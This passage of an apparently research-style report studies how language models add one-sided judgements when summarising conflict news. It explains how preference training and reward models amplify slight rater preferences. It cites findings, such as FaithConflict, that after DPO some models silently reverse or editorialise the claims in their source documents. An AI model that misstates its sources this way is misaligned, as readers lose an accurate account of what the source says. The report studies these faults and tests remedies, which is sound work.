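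Events in the war explain the "despite" phrases less well. "Russia advanced despite Ukrainian resistance" and "Ukraine resisted despite Russian advances" can describe the same day, but the first puts Russia's success in the main clause. Only 3 of the 65 territorial questions ended in "yes", so a sentence about the defenders holding on would often have been at least as accurate. But the models had to say whether a city would fall, which is a good reason to put the attacker in the main clause. The 444 explanations also contained only 36 such phrases.

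The models also wrote "if Russia succeeds" or something similar 60 times, but only twice considered what would follow if Russia failed. This difference is harder to explain by the question they were asked.

These counts don't show that the models added anything, because the researchers counted words in the explanations but not in the articles the models had been given. War reporting may contain the same imbalance. It would help to count the words in the articles, and also in the explanations that the models wrote without news. The second count is already possible because the researchers have published the explanations. They also tested a reversed question, "Will Russia fail to capture X?", and counting the words in those answers would show how much the original question contributed to the imbalance.

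The forecasts provide some evidence about where the lean comes from. Without news, the three models that could not have known the outcomes put the probability of Russian captures an average of 2.0 percentage points above the betting market's later prices. The gap rose to 3.4 points when the models had English news, a price chart, a war map and comments from the site's bettors. The market's prices were about 3.5 points too high, so the models' errors compared with real events were probably larger.

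Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the distortion comes mainly from the sources, but the model also seems to matter. In their results, the same material raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overestimate by 2.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by only 0.5. They also report that when the English material made a model more confident of a capture, the change was wrong 64–72% of the time. Even random increases in confidence would usually have been wrong, though, because almost all the questions ended in "no" and so most of the prices had to fall eventually.

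It is also debatable whether this lean favours Russia. Describing an army as successful isn't praise, and the explanations used the phrase "Russia claims", which casts doubt on what Russia says, 224 times. In the legal analyses, most of the one-sided pairs favoured Ukraine. A model could easily treat Ukraine as being in the right and Russia as winning. Anyone measuring slant in summaries of this war should count the two separately, because only the first is a judgement.

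### From free answers to restatements

Suppose a tester knows that a model favours Ukraine in legal analyses. Several other things would have to be true before the tester could conclude that the model will also add judgements in Ukraine's favour when it summarises a report.

The slant would have to persist when the task changes. It may not, since in the Swiss results, models that leaned left on a questionnaire moved to the centre when they voted on specific laws. The slant would also have to concern the parties to the war, because a model's answers on taxes and same-sex marriage don't predict how it will describe India and Pakistan.

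Any slant in a model's free answers would also have to persist when the model works from a source. In a free answer the model chooses the facts, the arguments and the conclusion, whereas in a summary the source supplies nearly all of these and the model mainly chooses wording and emphasis. The browser summaries that Xia and colleagues tested reduced political lean far more often than they added it, which suggests that a source and a plain instruction can suppress much of a model's slant. But the source doesn't remove every influence, as Zhou and Tan's name swaps and Edge's uneven use of the label "neutral" showed.

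Finally, a model's slant might not show in the words it adds, because it could favour one side by leaving words out. A model slanted towards Belmora might keep Belmora's accusations in its summaries and soften Arvia's. IssueBench contains a hint of this. The more positively GPT-4o mini wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to make it write a purely negative text when told to (a correlation of −0.65). Its texts often included unrequested points for the other side. The same habit in a summary would weaken judgements that go against the model's slant. A tester can check for this by comparing how many judgements the model keeps from the pro-Arvian and pro-Belmoran texts in the control set.

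None of these studies measured both free answers and restatements in the same models. Barmettler's study comes closest, because it compares abstract opinions with decisions about a supplied text, but the model still had to give a verdict. Khandoga and colleagues compared forecasts with and without supplied articles, but didn't ask for summaries.

A fairly simple direct test would score each model on two tasks for each pair of countries. In one, the model would answer open questions about who was to blame for an imaginary clash. In the other, it would summarise reports of a similar clash, in versions that swap the two countries' roles. Each score would measure how far the model favours one country. If the two scores rise and fall together, slant in free answers is a useful warning of slant in summaries.

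The test would need more than a few models. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 independent pairs of scores, and a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. Scores for the same model or the same countries aren't fully independent, so the test would need more pairs than this. Random error in the scores also lowers the measured correlation. If only half the variation in each score reflects real differences, a true correlation of 0.6 will look like 0.3. A tester who only wants to know whether one model's summaries are slanted can skip the free answers and spend the money on more swapped-actor pairs.

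## Whether preference training rewards confident, judging language

Preference training could encourage stance leakage if people prefer answers that sound sure and take a position. There is good evidence that this training penalises hedging, but much less about whether it rewards judgement, and the two effects are easy to confuse.

### How RLHF and DPO work

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, which is called pretraining. Its developers then train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training usually comes next. The older of the two main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

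1. Collect comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person chooses the better one. Developers repeat this many thousands of times.
2. Train a reward model. This second model gives any answer a score, called its reward. Developers adjust it until the answers that people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. Adjust the language model. It writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, since otherwise it could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

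The second step normally relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and only the difference between the rewards matters. If we know how often people prefer the first answer, we can work backwards to that difference:

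r₁ − r₂ = ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

In the third step, the algorithm tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting version, and β sets how heavily the movement counts. This problem has an exact solution. In the best possible model, each answer's probability is proportional to:

starting probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

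Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this solution to avoid training a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the solution to express an answer's reward through the change in that answer's probability. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that a person prefers one answer to another, using only the language model's probabilities. Developers then adjust the language model until the formula fits the comparisons. DPO and RLHF lead to the same model in theory, but they can differ in practice because PPO scores new answers during training, while DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs.

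### How a slight preference can become a habit

Suppose that two answers differ only in that one is worded more assertively, and that raters choose the assertive one 55% of the time. The difference in reward is ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or 0.20. If β is 0.1, a common setting for DPO, training multiplies the odds of the assertive wording by e^(0.20 ÷ 0.1), which is about 7.4.

If the model used that wording in 5% of its answers before training, the odds were 5 to 95. Multiplying them by 7.4 gives about 37 to 95, so after training the model uses the wording in 28% of its answers. The table shows how much this percentage depends on the raters and on β.

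| How often raters choose the assertive wording | Model's use after training, β = 0.1 | Model's use after training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 52% | 10.5% | 5.8% |
| 55% | 28.1% | 7.3% |

The first row matters as much as the last. If raters slightly dislike a wording, the same training nearly eliminates it.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are equal in every other respect, that raters have the same preference whatever the prompt, and that training continues until the model reaches the best solution. Real training usually stops earlier, which makes the change smaller. Developers may also rescale the rewards, which changes the effect of a β of 0.1.

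It also assumes that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models can exaggerate it. In a sample of the data used to train four reward models, people chose an answer with technical jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time, close to the figure in the example. On test pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the models favoured jargon much more strongly than human raters did, so their choices conflicted with those of most raters in more than half of the pairs.

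Bharadwaj and colleagues saw the same pattern when they averaged across jargon, length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's (+0.36). A 55% preference among raters could therefore have a larger effect than the formula predicts, or an effect in a direction the raters would not endorse.

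### Confident tone

A sentence can be confident without expressing a judgement, as in "Belmora bombed an Arvian airfield on Tuesday", or express a judgement while hedging, as in "Belmora may have overreacted". A preference for confident answers would therefore not by itself explain why a model calls a country "aggressive".

The evidence on confidence is fairly consistent. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected ratings of 1,500 model outputs, including summaries of news articles. Hidden instructions had made some outputs assertive and others cautious. One group of people rated quality and another rated assertiveness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

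That correlation doesn't prove that assertive wording caused the higher ratings, since good answers may sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which could easily make an answer worse. People rated the cautious outputs clearly lowest, but rated the assertive ones only slightly above those written without any such instruction.

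In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a similar asymmetry in four sets of comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.0% of the texts people rejected and 4.5% of those they chose. But emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Depending on how one reads that figure, they preferred the plain text between 52% and 55% of the time, the range covered by the last two rows of the table.

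Zhou and colleagues then had the reward model score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers began. Plain answers scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged answers implies that people would choose the plain answer more than 99% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions were much simpler than most of the training data, but it suggests that this reward model also exaggerated a mild human preference.

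Newer reward models still penalise hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones on factual and mathematical questions. It compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the direct one higher, although the hedged one was more honest. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

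However, a bias in one reward model may be absent or reversed in another. Older reward models are known to give long answers higher scores. Fein and colleagues found that several recent ones, trained on data selected to remove that bias, gave long answers lower scores even when they were correct. A tester therefore can't assume that a commercial assistant's reward model has the same biases as the open ones researchers can examine.

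Preference training does seem to make language models hedge less. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. Models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ratings, while the SFT versions of the same models gave a wider range. The researchers also gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence rating after it and one with a low rating. The reward models usually scored the copy with the high rating higher, whether or not the answer was good.

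Leng and colleagues also retrained a reward model to favour high confidence ratings only on good answers, and then used it in PPO. The resulting language models judged their own reliability better than models trained on the same prompts with the original reward model. Since the main difference was the reward model, the original's bias probably caused at least part of the overconfidence.

So raters and reward models penalise hedging, but there is little evidence that they reward emphatic certainty. Most neutral sentences in war reports are already plain, so a penalty on hedging gives a model no reason to change "bombed" to "savagely bombed" when it summarises them.

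Preference training could still encourage one kind of stance leakage. An attribution works rather like a hedge, because "Belmora's minister called it an act of terrorism" commits the writer to less than "an act of terrorism" does. If raters or reward models treat attributions like hedges, preference training would favour summaries that drop the attribution. This is only a guess, since these experiments tested phrases about the answerer's own uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure", rather than attributions to a named person.

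Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers' labels. The crowdworkers missed some outputs that misrepresented their source text, and they missed more when the output was assertive. Even raters who want summaries to be faithful can't penalise an unfaithful one if its assertive wording leads them to overlook the error.

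### Judging words

There is much less evidence on whether preference training rewards judging language. The closest work on reward models concerns political opinions. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), researchers gave open reward models pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. All the models gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements. The researchers then took data meant to teach only the difference between true and false statements, removed explicitly political content, and trained new reward models on it. In 11 out of 12 cases, these models also scored the left-leaning statements higher.

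This shows that a reward model can favour one opinion over another, even when its developers didn't set out to train it on politics. But both statements in each pair expressed an opinion, so the test can't show whether the reward models prefer an opinion to a neutral statement. It also provides little evidence about wars between countries, where the sides often don't correspond to left and right.

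None of these studies asked people or reward models to choose between two summaries that differ only in a judging word. So it is still a hypothesis that preference training rewards added judgement, although there is good evidence that it penalises hedging.

Preference training may instead discourage judging language, because raters may punish opinions, particularly if their instructions tell them to. Hosking and colleagues included "giving opinions" in a list of ten errors for crowdworkers to mark, as part of a category for chatbots that exceed their proper role. Such errors were so rare that the researchers left the category out of their experiment on assertiveness. Their rarity is weak evidence that training had already discouraged open opinions. AI browsers' tendency to make political news more neutral also fits this hypothesis.

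Both hypotheses could be true, each for a different kind of wording. Raters can easily recognise "I think Belmora is in the wrong" as an opinion. They are less likely to notice "disproportionate" in an otherwise factual sentence, and they would have to check the source to know that the model added it. Preference training could then remove open opinions while having no effect on loaded adjectives, or even encouraging them if they make a summary more vivid.

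Preference training could also create a slant if raters have no general liking for judgement but favour one side. Suppose that 60% of raters sympathise with Arvia and 40% with Belmora. Each rater chooses a summary that criticises the other side over a neutral one 70% of the time, and chooses one that criticises their own side only 30% of the time. The share of all choices that go to the summary criticising Belmora is then:

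0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

The summary that criticises Arvia is chosen 46% of the time. Averaged over the two sides, raters show no preference for judgement. But suppose the model originally criticised each side in 5% of its summaries. With a β of 0.1 and the earlier assumptions, after training it would criticise Belmora in about 21% of its summaries and Arvia in just under 1%.

The numbers are invented, but they show why an experiment should record which side a judgement favours as well as whether raters like it. They also show that a small imbalance among raters could matter. Outsiders can't easily check for one because developers rarely publish their raters' views on particular wars.

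### FaithConflict

The most direct evidence that preference training affects restatements comes from *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, FaithConflict, contains 940 pairs of short documents. Each document reports that a large research project has confirmed a claim, and the two documents in a pair are identical except for that claim. One claim is generally accepted by models, such as that mRNA vaccines do not alter DNA, and the other is generally rejected, such as that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter DNA.

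The researchers asked 22 checkpoints (versions of models saved at particular stages of training) to summarise each document in one sentence. An LLM judge then compared each summary with its source. A faithful summary reports the claim as it appears in the document, even if the claim is false. It may also include a clearly separate note disagreeing with the claim.

The study's main measure is the faithfulness gap, which is the percentage of faithful summaries for accepted claims minus the percentage for rejected ones. Under the basic prompt, the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 points across all 22 checkpoints.

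The gap grew during preference training. In Tulu-3 70B, an open model, it rose from 4.2 points after SFT to 31.2 points after DPO. It rose from 6.3 to 26.1 points in Tulu-3 8B and roughly doubled in two versions of OLMo-3, another open model.

One of the judge's labels, "editorial labelling", is very close to stance leakage. It means that the summary inserts evaluative words absent from the source, such as "falsely" or "debunked". The table shows how Tulu-3 70B's summaries changed. The "contested" claims, which are part of the full set of 940, concern politics, history, morality and open scientific questions, on which the researchers did not expect models to have a firm view.

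| Tulu-3 70B's summaries of the "rejected" versions | All 940: after SFT | All 940: after DPO | 306 contested: after SFT | 306 contested: after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 92.9% | 65.5% | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Weakens the claim, for example from "confirmed" to "claims" | 3.5% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Editorial labelling | 0.6% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adds a correction afterwards | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% | 0% |
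| States the opposite without saying so | 2.8% | 23.9% | 0% | 5.6% |

Editorial labelling became about eight times as common, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the fall in faithfulness. Most of the fall came from summaries that reversed the document's claim. For example, a document might report that a study had confirmed a stereotype, and the summary would say the study had found no evidence for it.

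The rate of editorial labelling also depended on the prompt's opening line. The tests reported in the table began with "You are a helpful assistant." Without that line, editorial labelling rose from zero after SFT to 11.6% after DPO. Measuring added judgement with a single prompt could therefore give a rate less than half, or more than double, the rate under another ordinary prompt.

These results apply only indirectly to neutral reports of conflicts. The claims in the documents are stated as established fact, but models have learned to treat them as false or harmful. A neutral report that Belmora bombed an airfield contains no such claim for a model to correct. Stance leakage also concerns judgements of a party or an event, whereas words such as "falsely" express a judgement of a claim. The two overlap when a model writes that a government "falsely claimed" something.

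The results for contested claims are the most relevant. Tulu-3 70B summarised documents arguing for either side of a political question about equally faithfully, and the gap stayed near zero, at −1.0 points before DPO and −1.3 after it. The model added no editorial labels to the "rejected" versions of these claims before or after DPO.

However, a gap of zero does not rule out changes that affect both versions. On contested claims, wording that weakened the claim nearly disappeared after DPO, which fits the evidence that preference training penalises hedging. The model also reversed the document's claim more often, with the rate rising from zero to 5.6% in summaries of the "rejected" versions and from 1.3% to 5.9% in summaries of the "accepted" ones. It did not favour the versions that the researchers had expected it to accept.

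Zahraei and colleagues also tested the reward model that Tulu 3's developers released. They used fixed templates to write a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document, so that length and style stayed the same. The faithful response scored higher in 98.5% of the political pairs. It scored higher in only 78.6% of pairs about health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes, and in 23.1% of pairs about simple factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth.

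For political content, this reward model strongly favoured faithfulness, which counts against the idea that preference training generally teaches models to override their sources. But the templates were artificial. When the researchers tested summaries that models had written on health, science and stereotypes, the reward model showed no significant preference either way. They suggest that unfaithful summaries by real models often score well because they are fluent and well organised. A well-written summary containing a loaded adjective could score well for the same reason.

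The content of the comparisons used in preference training matters a good deal. When the researchers repeated DPO on Tulu-3 8B with pairs that rewarded faithful summaries of rejected claims, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. "Stance Leakage" explicitly rejects the conclusion that DPO causes the problem, since another algorithm trained on the original comparisons might have had the same effect.

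Removing safety-related examples from training made much less difference. In a separate set of models that the researchers trained, the gap after DPO was 21.8 points with the safety examples and 20.2 without them. On health, science and stereotypes alone, removing them reduced the gap from 40.4 points to 32.9. Safety training explains part of the behaviour on those topics, but not most of it.

### Other possible causes

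Even if preference training has no effect, models could add judgement for at least four other reasons. Each predicts something different.

| Possible cause | How it would add judgement | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Word associations from pretraining | The model has often seen a word such as "aggression" near one country's name | The word appears before preference training, and swapping the countries' names changes how often |
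| Compression | One loaded word replaces a sentence of facts | More judgements per 100 words in shorter summaries |
| A habit of ending on a verdict | The model has learned from essays and analyses that finish with a conclusion | Judgements cluster in the last sentence |
| Mixed search results | The model takes a word from a page other than the one it cites | The judgements disappear when the model has only one source |

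Word associations are the simplest explanation for a slant. If "aggression" follows "Russian" much more often than it follows "Ukrainian" in a model's training text, the model will tend to reproduce that pattern unless later training changes it. But word associations are a weaker explanation for why a model would add a judgement when it could copy a neutral word from the source.

Compression explains that better. A headline writer who has room for one verb may choose "retaliated" because it conveys both the bombing and its connection to the previous day's rockets. Xia and colleagues found that compression was the most common reason for the added negativity in browser summaries. A model could choose such a verb for the same reason, without any preference for judging language.

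The habit of ending on a verdict may come partly from preference training, if raters think an answer with a conclusion is more complete. It could equally come from supervised fine-tuning, since developers choose the example answers. Pastorino and Moosavi found that systems with extra training on one-sentence BBC summaries framed the news less often, which suggests that imitating restrained examples can also make models less judgemental.

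Mixed search results are the easiest of the four causes to rule out, because a tester only has to turn search off.

These causes can also combine. Pretraining might make "aggressive" slightly more likely for one country, compression might make the model more likely to use an adjective, and preference training might then raise the rate at which it uses the word from 2% to 13%. The formula can only amplify wording the model already uses sometimes, so the question is how much each stage contributes.

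### An experiment to separate the causes

The experiment needs two parts. The first would test what raters prefer and what reward models score highly, and the second would test whether those preferences and scores change a language model's summaries.

For the first part, the researcher would take certified neutral reports and write four versions of a summary of each. The versions combine two levels of confidence with the presence or absence of a judgement:

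| | No judgement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Belmora bombed an Arvian airfield. | Belmora carried out a disproportionate attack on an Arvian airfield. |
| Hedged | Belmora appears to have bombed an Arvian airfield. | Belmora appears to have carried out a disproportionate attack on an Arvian airfield. |

Half of the judgements should criticise one party and half the other, and the researcher should also make a version of every summary with the parties swapped. If a language model writes the summaries, the method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used is worth copying. They had a model rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing those two texts is fairer than comparing a rewritten text with an original, because both have been rewritten.

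People would then choose between pairs of summaries. Only some raters should see the source, and some should be told to penalise added opinion. If raters choose the summary with added judgement more than half the time without the source but less than half the time with it, they choose it because they fail to notice the addition, not because they want it. Several reward models should score the same pairs.

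A study needs about 780 independent comparisons to distinguish a true preference of 55% from no preference, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The comparisons should come from many reports and many raters. Researchers should also ask raters which side they sympathise with, because a preference of 70% in one group and 30% in the other would average to 50% if the groups were equally large.

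The second part would start from one SFT checkpoint and train several versions of it:

1. One version receives no preference training.
2. One receives DPO on ordinary comparisons.
3. One receives DPO after the researcher removes every comparison in which only one answer contains an added judgement. Extra copies of the remaining comparisons keep the amount of training the same.
4. One receives DPO on the full set, with the choice reversed wherever people preferred the answer with the added judgement.
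5. One receives PPO, with a reward model trained on the same comparisons as the second version.

Each version would then summarise the same neutral reports without access to search. If the second version adds more judgement than the first but the third does not, the raters' choices about judging language are probably responsible. If the second and third both add more than the first, by the same amount, some other preference is responsible, such as the dislike of hedging. If all the versions add judgement at the same rate, the cause is pretraining, SFT or the task. The fifth version would show whether the choice of algorithm matters, which Zahraei and colleagues could not determine.

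The same test can check the other causes with little extra work. Asking for a paraphrase, an 80-word summary and a headline would measure the effect of compression. Recording where each judgement appears would show whether judgements cluster at the end. Swapping the countries' names would reveal associations between those names and judging words. A final condition could be to place the neutral report among other pages that contain judging words.

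A researcher could begin without training a model, because the developers of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 have published checkpoints from before and after preference training. If DPO raised the rate of added judgement from 5% to 28%, as in the worked example, having each checkpoint summarize the same set of about 40 different reports would probably be enough to detect the increase. Detecting a rise of only a few percentage points would take hundreds of reports.

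## Reducing added judgement

Adding a sentence to the prompt is the easiest remedy, and training the model further takes the most work. Any remedy can also cause neutralisation, so a tester should try each one on the slanted control texts as well as on the neutral reports.

### Asking for neutrality

A tester can start by adding an instruction to the plain prompt, such as "Do not praise, blame or excuse either party in your own voice. If the report contains such a judgement, keep it and say who made it." Without the second sentence, the model could comply by deleting every judgement in the report.

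The evidence on such prompts is discouraging. In April 2026, Huang and colleagues published a test based on FairNews, their dataset of 742 articles about 181 events. Each event has articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers, which the model had to combine into one summary. The researchers first scored 13 versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with a plain prompt. They then tried four other prompts on a mid-sized model from each family:

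- The "instruction" prompt asked the model to separate facts from opinions and balance the perspectives.
- The "persona" prompt told the model that it was an unbiased assistant.
- The "structured" prompt gave a list of rules, such as representing several sides and adding no opinions.
- The "reference" prompt named each publisher and its political leaning. It also asked the model to preserve the sentiment towards people and groups "without amplifying or softening it".

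| Measure | What it records | Effect of the four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralisation | Share of the summary's sentences with a neutral tone | Rose for most models |
| Equal fairness | Gap between the most and least represented political sides | Mixed |
| Ratio fairness | Difference between the political mix of the summary and that of the articles | Mixed, though "instruction" and "persona" generally helped |
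| Entity coverage | Share of the articles' named people, places and organisations that the summary keeps | Fell in all three families |
| Entity sentiment | Difference between the summary's attitude to named parties and the articles' attitude | Barely changed |

Entity sentiment is the closest of these to stance leakage. To measure it, a program finds the names that appear in both the articles and the summary and keeps the two most frequent. The NewsSentiment classifier then labels the sentences as negative, neutral or positive towards each name. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the articles' labels and the summary's labels, which is the least movement needed to make the two sets match.

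One example concerns Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The articles were negative towards Mueller in 5% of sentences and neutral in the rest. The summary called the investigation "controversial" and Mueller's tactics "aggressive", and 67% of its sentences were negative. Matching the summary to the articles would mean moving 62% of its labels one step, from negative to neutral, so the distance is 0.62.

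With the plain prompt, all 13 models averaged between 0.28 and 0.34, and none of the other prompts changed these averages much. The "reference" prompt asked for exactly what the measure rewards, but the much simpler "instruction" prompt gave the best overall improvement.

Huang and colleagues suspect that attitudes to particular people and groups are too deeply embedded in a model for prompts to change. The measure may also be partly responsible. Suppose that 30% of the articles' sentences about a country are negative and the rest neutral, and that the summary mentions the country three times. Copying three of those sentences at random would give an average distance of about 0.21, even without bias. Much of a score near 0.3 could therefore be sampling noise, which no prompt can remove. Scoring sentences copied at random from FairNews would show how large this noise is.

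Prompts also failed to restore faithfulness in the FaithConflict tests, although Alessa and colleagues had some success with methods aimed at particular faults.

These prompts also had side effects. The fall in entity coverage means the summaries left out more of the people and organisations in the news. The "reference" prompt produced the most neutral sentences, but its summaries also shared the least wording with the articles. The "structured" prompt told the model to acknowledge when an article was one-sided, which encourages it to add a judgement of the source.

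### Keeping attributions

A more specific instruction is to name the speaker of every accusation, compliment or excuse, and to leave out the judgement if there is no room to name the speaker. A simple program can check part of this by searching the summary for loaded words that appear only in quotations in the source, and flagging any sentence that uses one without the speaker's name or title.

Indirect evidence suggests that prompts can reduce added judgement. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) compared five prompts for summarising articles without losing their moral language. The articles contained 4.3 quotations on average, while Llama 3 70B's summaries contained 1.2 with a plain prompt. Three of the other prompts asked the model to keep specific morally loaded words, and those summaries contained 3.3 to 4.0 quotations. The researchers counted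 quotations but didn't check whether the summaries attributed each judgement to the right source.

More quotations also mean more chances to misquote. In one article, protesters said it was "very regrettable that the United States has taken a negative stand". A summary reported that they called the American position a "regrettable" and "negative" stand. This splits one quotation into two and applies "regrettable" to the stand itself rather than to the fact that the United States had taken it.

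Models can also attribute too much. "Belmora says it bombed an airfield" makes the bombing sound doubtful even when nobody disputes it. The instruction to attribute should therefore cover judgements and disputed claims, but not agreed facts.

### Restricting evaluative words to those in the source

A stricter method is to list the source's evaluative expressions before the model writes, and to tell the model in the prompt to use no others. Each entry needs to name the speaker, because listing "act of terrorism" without one would let the model present a minister's accusation as fact.

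Liscio and colleagues tested something similar, but asked the model to preserve the listed words instead of forbidding all others. Eight media and communication researchers each compared five summaries of each of three articles, 24 articles in all, and explained why some summaries were better. Liscio and colleagues then labelled the explanations. The percentages in the table are shares of those labels, not of summaries, and the counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

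| Prompt | Labels for added moral framing | Labels for lost moral framing | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a summary | 2.6% (1 of 38) | 57.9% (22) | 2.83 |
| Told to preserve the moral framing | 14.3% (7 of 49) | 34.7% (17) | 3.46 |
| Model first lists the moral words itself | 23.4% (11 of 47) | 21.3% (10) | 3.67 |
| People supply the words | 16.7% (6 of 36) | 41.7% (15) | 3.71 |
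| Trained classifier supplies the words | 2.4% (1 of 41) | 2.4% (1) | 3.96 |

Asking the model to preserve moral framing seems to have made it add some. One summary called the news "a blow for the Trump campaign", a judgement that was not in the article.

The likely reason is that the model was bad at finding the moral words. Its lists had an F1 of about 0.22 against human annotations, compared with 0.47 for the classifier. If a model lists a neutral word as moral and then rewrites the passage to preserve that word's moral force, it could easily turn a neutral passage into a judgement.

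That can't be the whole explanation, because added framing was also common when people supplied the words. Their lists were the longest, with a median of 21.5 words to fit into a 200-word summary, so the model may have forced some words into sentences where they didn't belong. Every prompt except the plain one also told the model that it was "a moral expert", which may have encouraged it to moralise, but the classifier version included that phrase and added very little framing.

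The sample is too small to settle this. An expert could make the same complaint about a summary in up to four comparisons, so the 11 labels for added framing might come from as few as three summaries. The experts rated all four of the more elaborate prompts significantly higher than the plain one, but the ratings of those four didn't differ reliably from one another.

Crowdworkers' ratings of summaries of 60 articles provide somewhat stronger evidence for supplying the words. They gave the classifier version 3.40 out of 5 for preserving the passages they thought morally framed, and the plain prompt 3.15, a significant but small difference.

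For a conflict report, the instruction "use no evaluative words except these" is probably safer than "keep as many of these as possible", which can lead the model to include a minor insult and leave out an important fact. However, the extraction step will miss some of the source's judgements, and the first instruction will then require the model to omit them.

### A second pass that checks and edits

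A practitioner can remove added judgements afterwards instead of trying to prevent them. The two-step detector described earlier extracts each judgement from the summary and looks for it in the source. A person or another model then receives only the flagged words and the matching source passage, with instructions to edit only those words.

The invented report from the section on detection shows why the result needs a second check. In that report, Belmora's minister called Arvia's rocket fire an act of terrorism, and Arvia's president called Belmora's bombing barbaric. The summary read:

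"An Arvian act of terrorism killed four soldiers on Monday. On Tuesday Belmora punished Arvia with a measured strike on an airfield, killing two mechanics. Arvia's president called the bombing barbaric."

1. **Detection.** The detector flags "act of terrorism", "punished" and "measured", but passes "barbaric".
2. **Edit.** The editor removes all three: "Arvian rockets killed four soldiers on Monday. On Tuesday Belmora bombed an Arvian airfield, killing two mechanics. Arvia's president called the bombing barbaric."
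3. **Recheck.** Nothing in the new version is an addition. But the source reports an accusation from each side, and the summary now contains only Arvia's. The edit has replaced a summary that favoured Belmora with one that favours Arvia.
4. **Second edit.** The editor restores the minister: "Arvian rockets killed four soldiers on Monday, in what Belmora's defence minister called an act of terrorism." The other two sentences stay as they are.

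The final version is only two words longer than the original. To catch the fault in step 3, the recheck has to cover both judgements that appear only in the summary and those that appear only in the source. If a summary still fails after two rounds, a person should rewrite it.

*AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that turns Reddit discussions into news articles, then automatically detects and edits biased sentences. The program bias-detector flags the sentences, and a small model, trained on Wikipedia's neutrality edits, rewrites them. If the rewrite isn't neutral enough, the system uses a larger language model instead. It doesn't automate the comparison with a source.

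Ghosh and colleagues report that the small models reduced bias by 82% and 85%, and that adding the larger model raised the reduction to 92%. These figures are the average fall in the bias detector's estimate of the probability that a sentence is biased. They do not measure whether readers would find the rewrites less biased or whether the rewrites kept the right judgements.

The published examples give some reason for doubt. AutoJourn changed "these contentious dynamics" to "these dynamics", and "a careful blend of diplomacy" to "a blend of diplomacy". Neither adjective praised or blamed the United States or China, the countries in the article. If a source had called the relationship contentious, deleting the word would be neutralisation. Even small edits can introduce mistakes, as when one rewrite changed "US-China" to "us-china".

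False alarms are a problem for any automatic second pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 summaries, 40 contained added judgement, and the detector flagged 32 of those along with 48 clean ones. If the editor repaired all 32, the rate would fall from 4% to 0.8%. But if editing damaged one in six of the 48 clean summaries, the eight new faults would cancel a quarter of the benefit. The editor should therefore be able to leave a flagged summary unchanged. Human coders or a different detector should measure the final rate, since the editing has already adapted the text to the first detector.

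### Choosing among several outputs

Another approach is to generate several summaries of each report and have a judge pick the most faithful. Suppose a model adds judgement to 6% of its summaries, and a perfect judge picks a clean summary out of three whenever there is one. If the three summaries were independent, all three would be faulty for about 0.02% of reports. With the intra-article correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, all three would be faulty for about 1%, because some reports lead the model to make the same addition every time. That would still be a large improvement on 6%, but a real judge would reduce the rate by less.

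Huang and colleagues tried a version of this on FairNews. The largest model in each family compared summaries by all the family's models in pairs, and the summary with the most wins became the final one. Llama's results improved on equal fairness and otherwise stayed about the same. Qwen's hardly changed, and Gemma's got worse on everything except ratio fairness. Sentiment towards named parties did not improve in any family.

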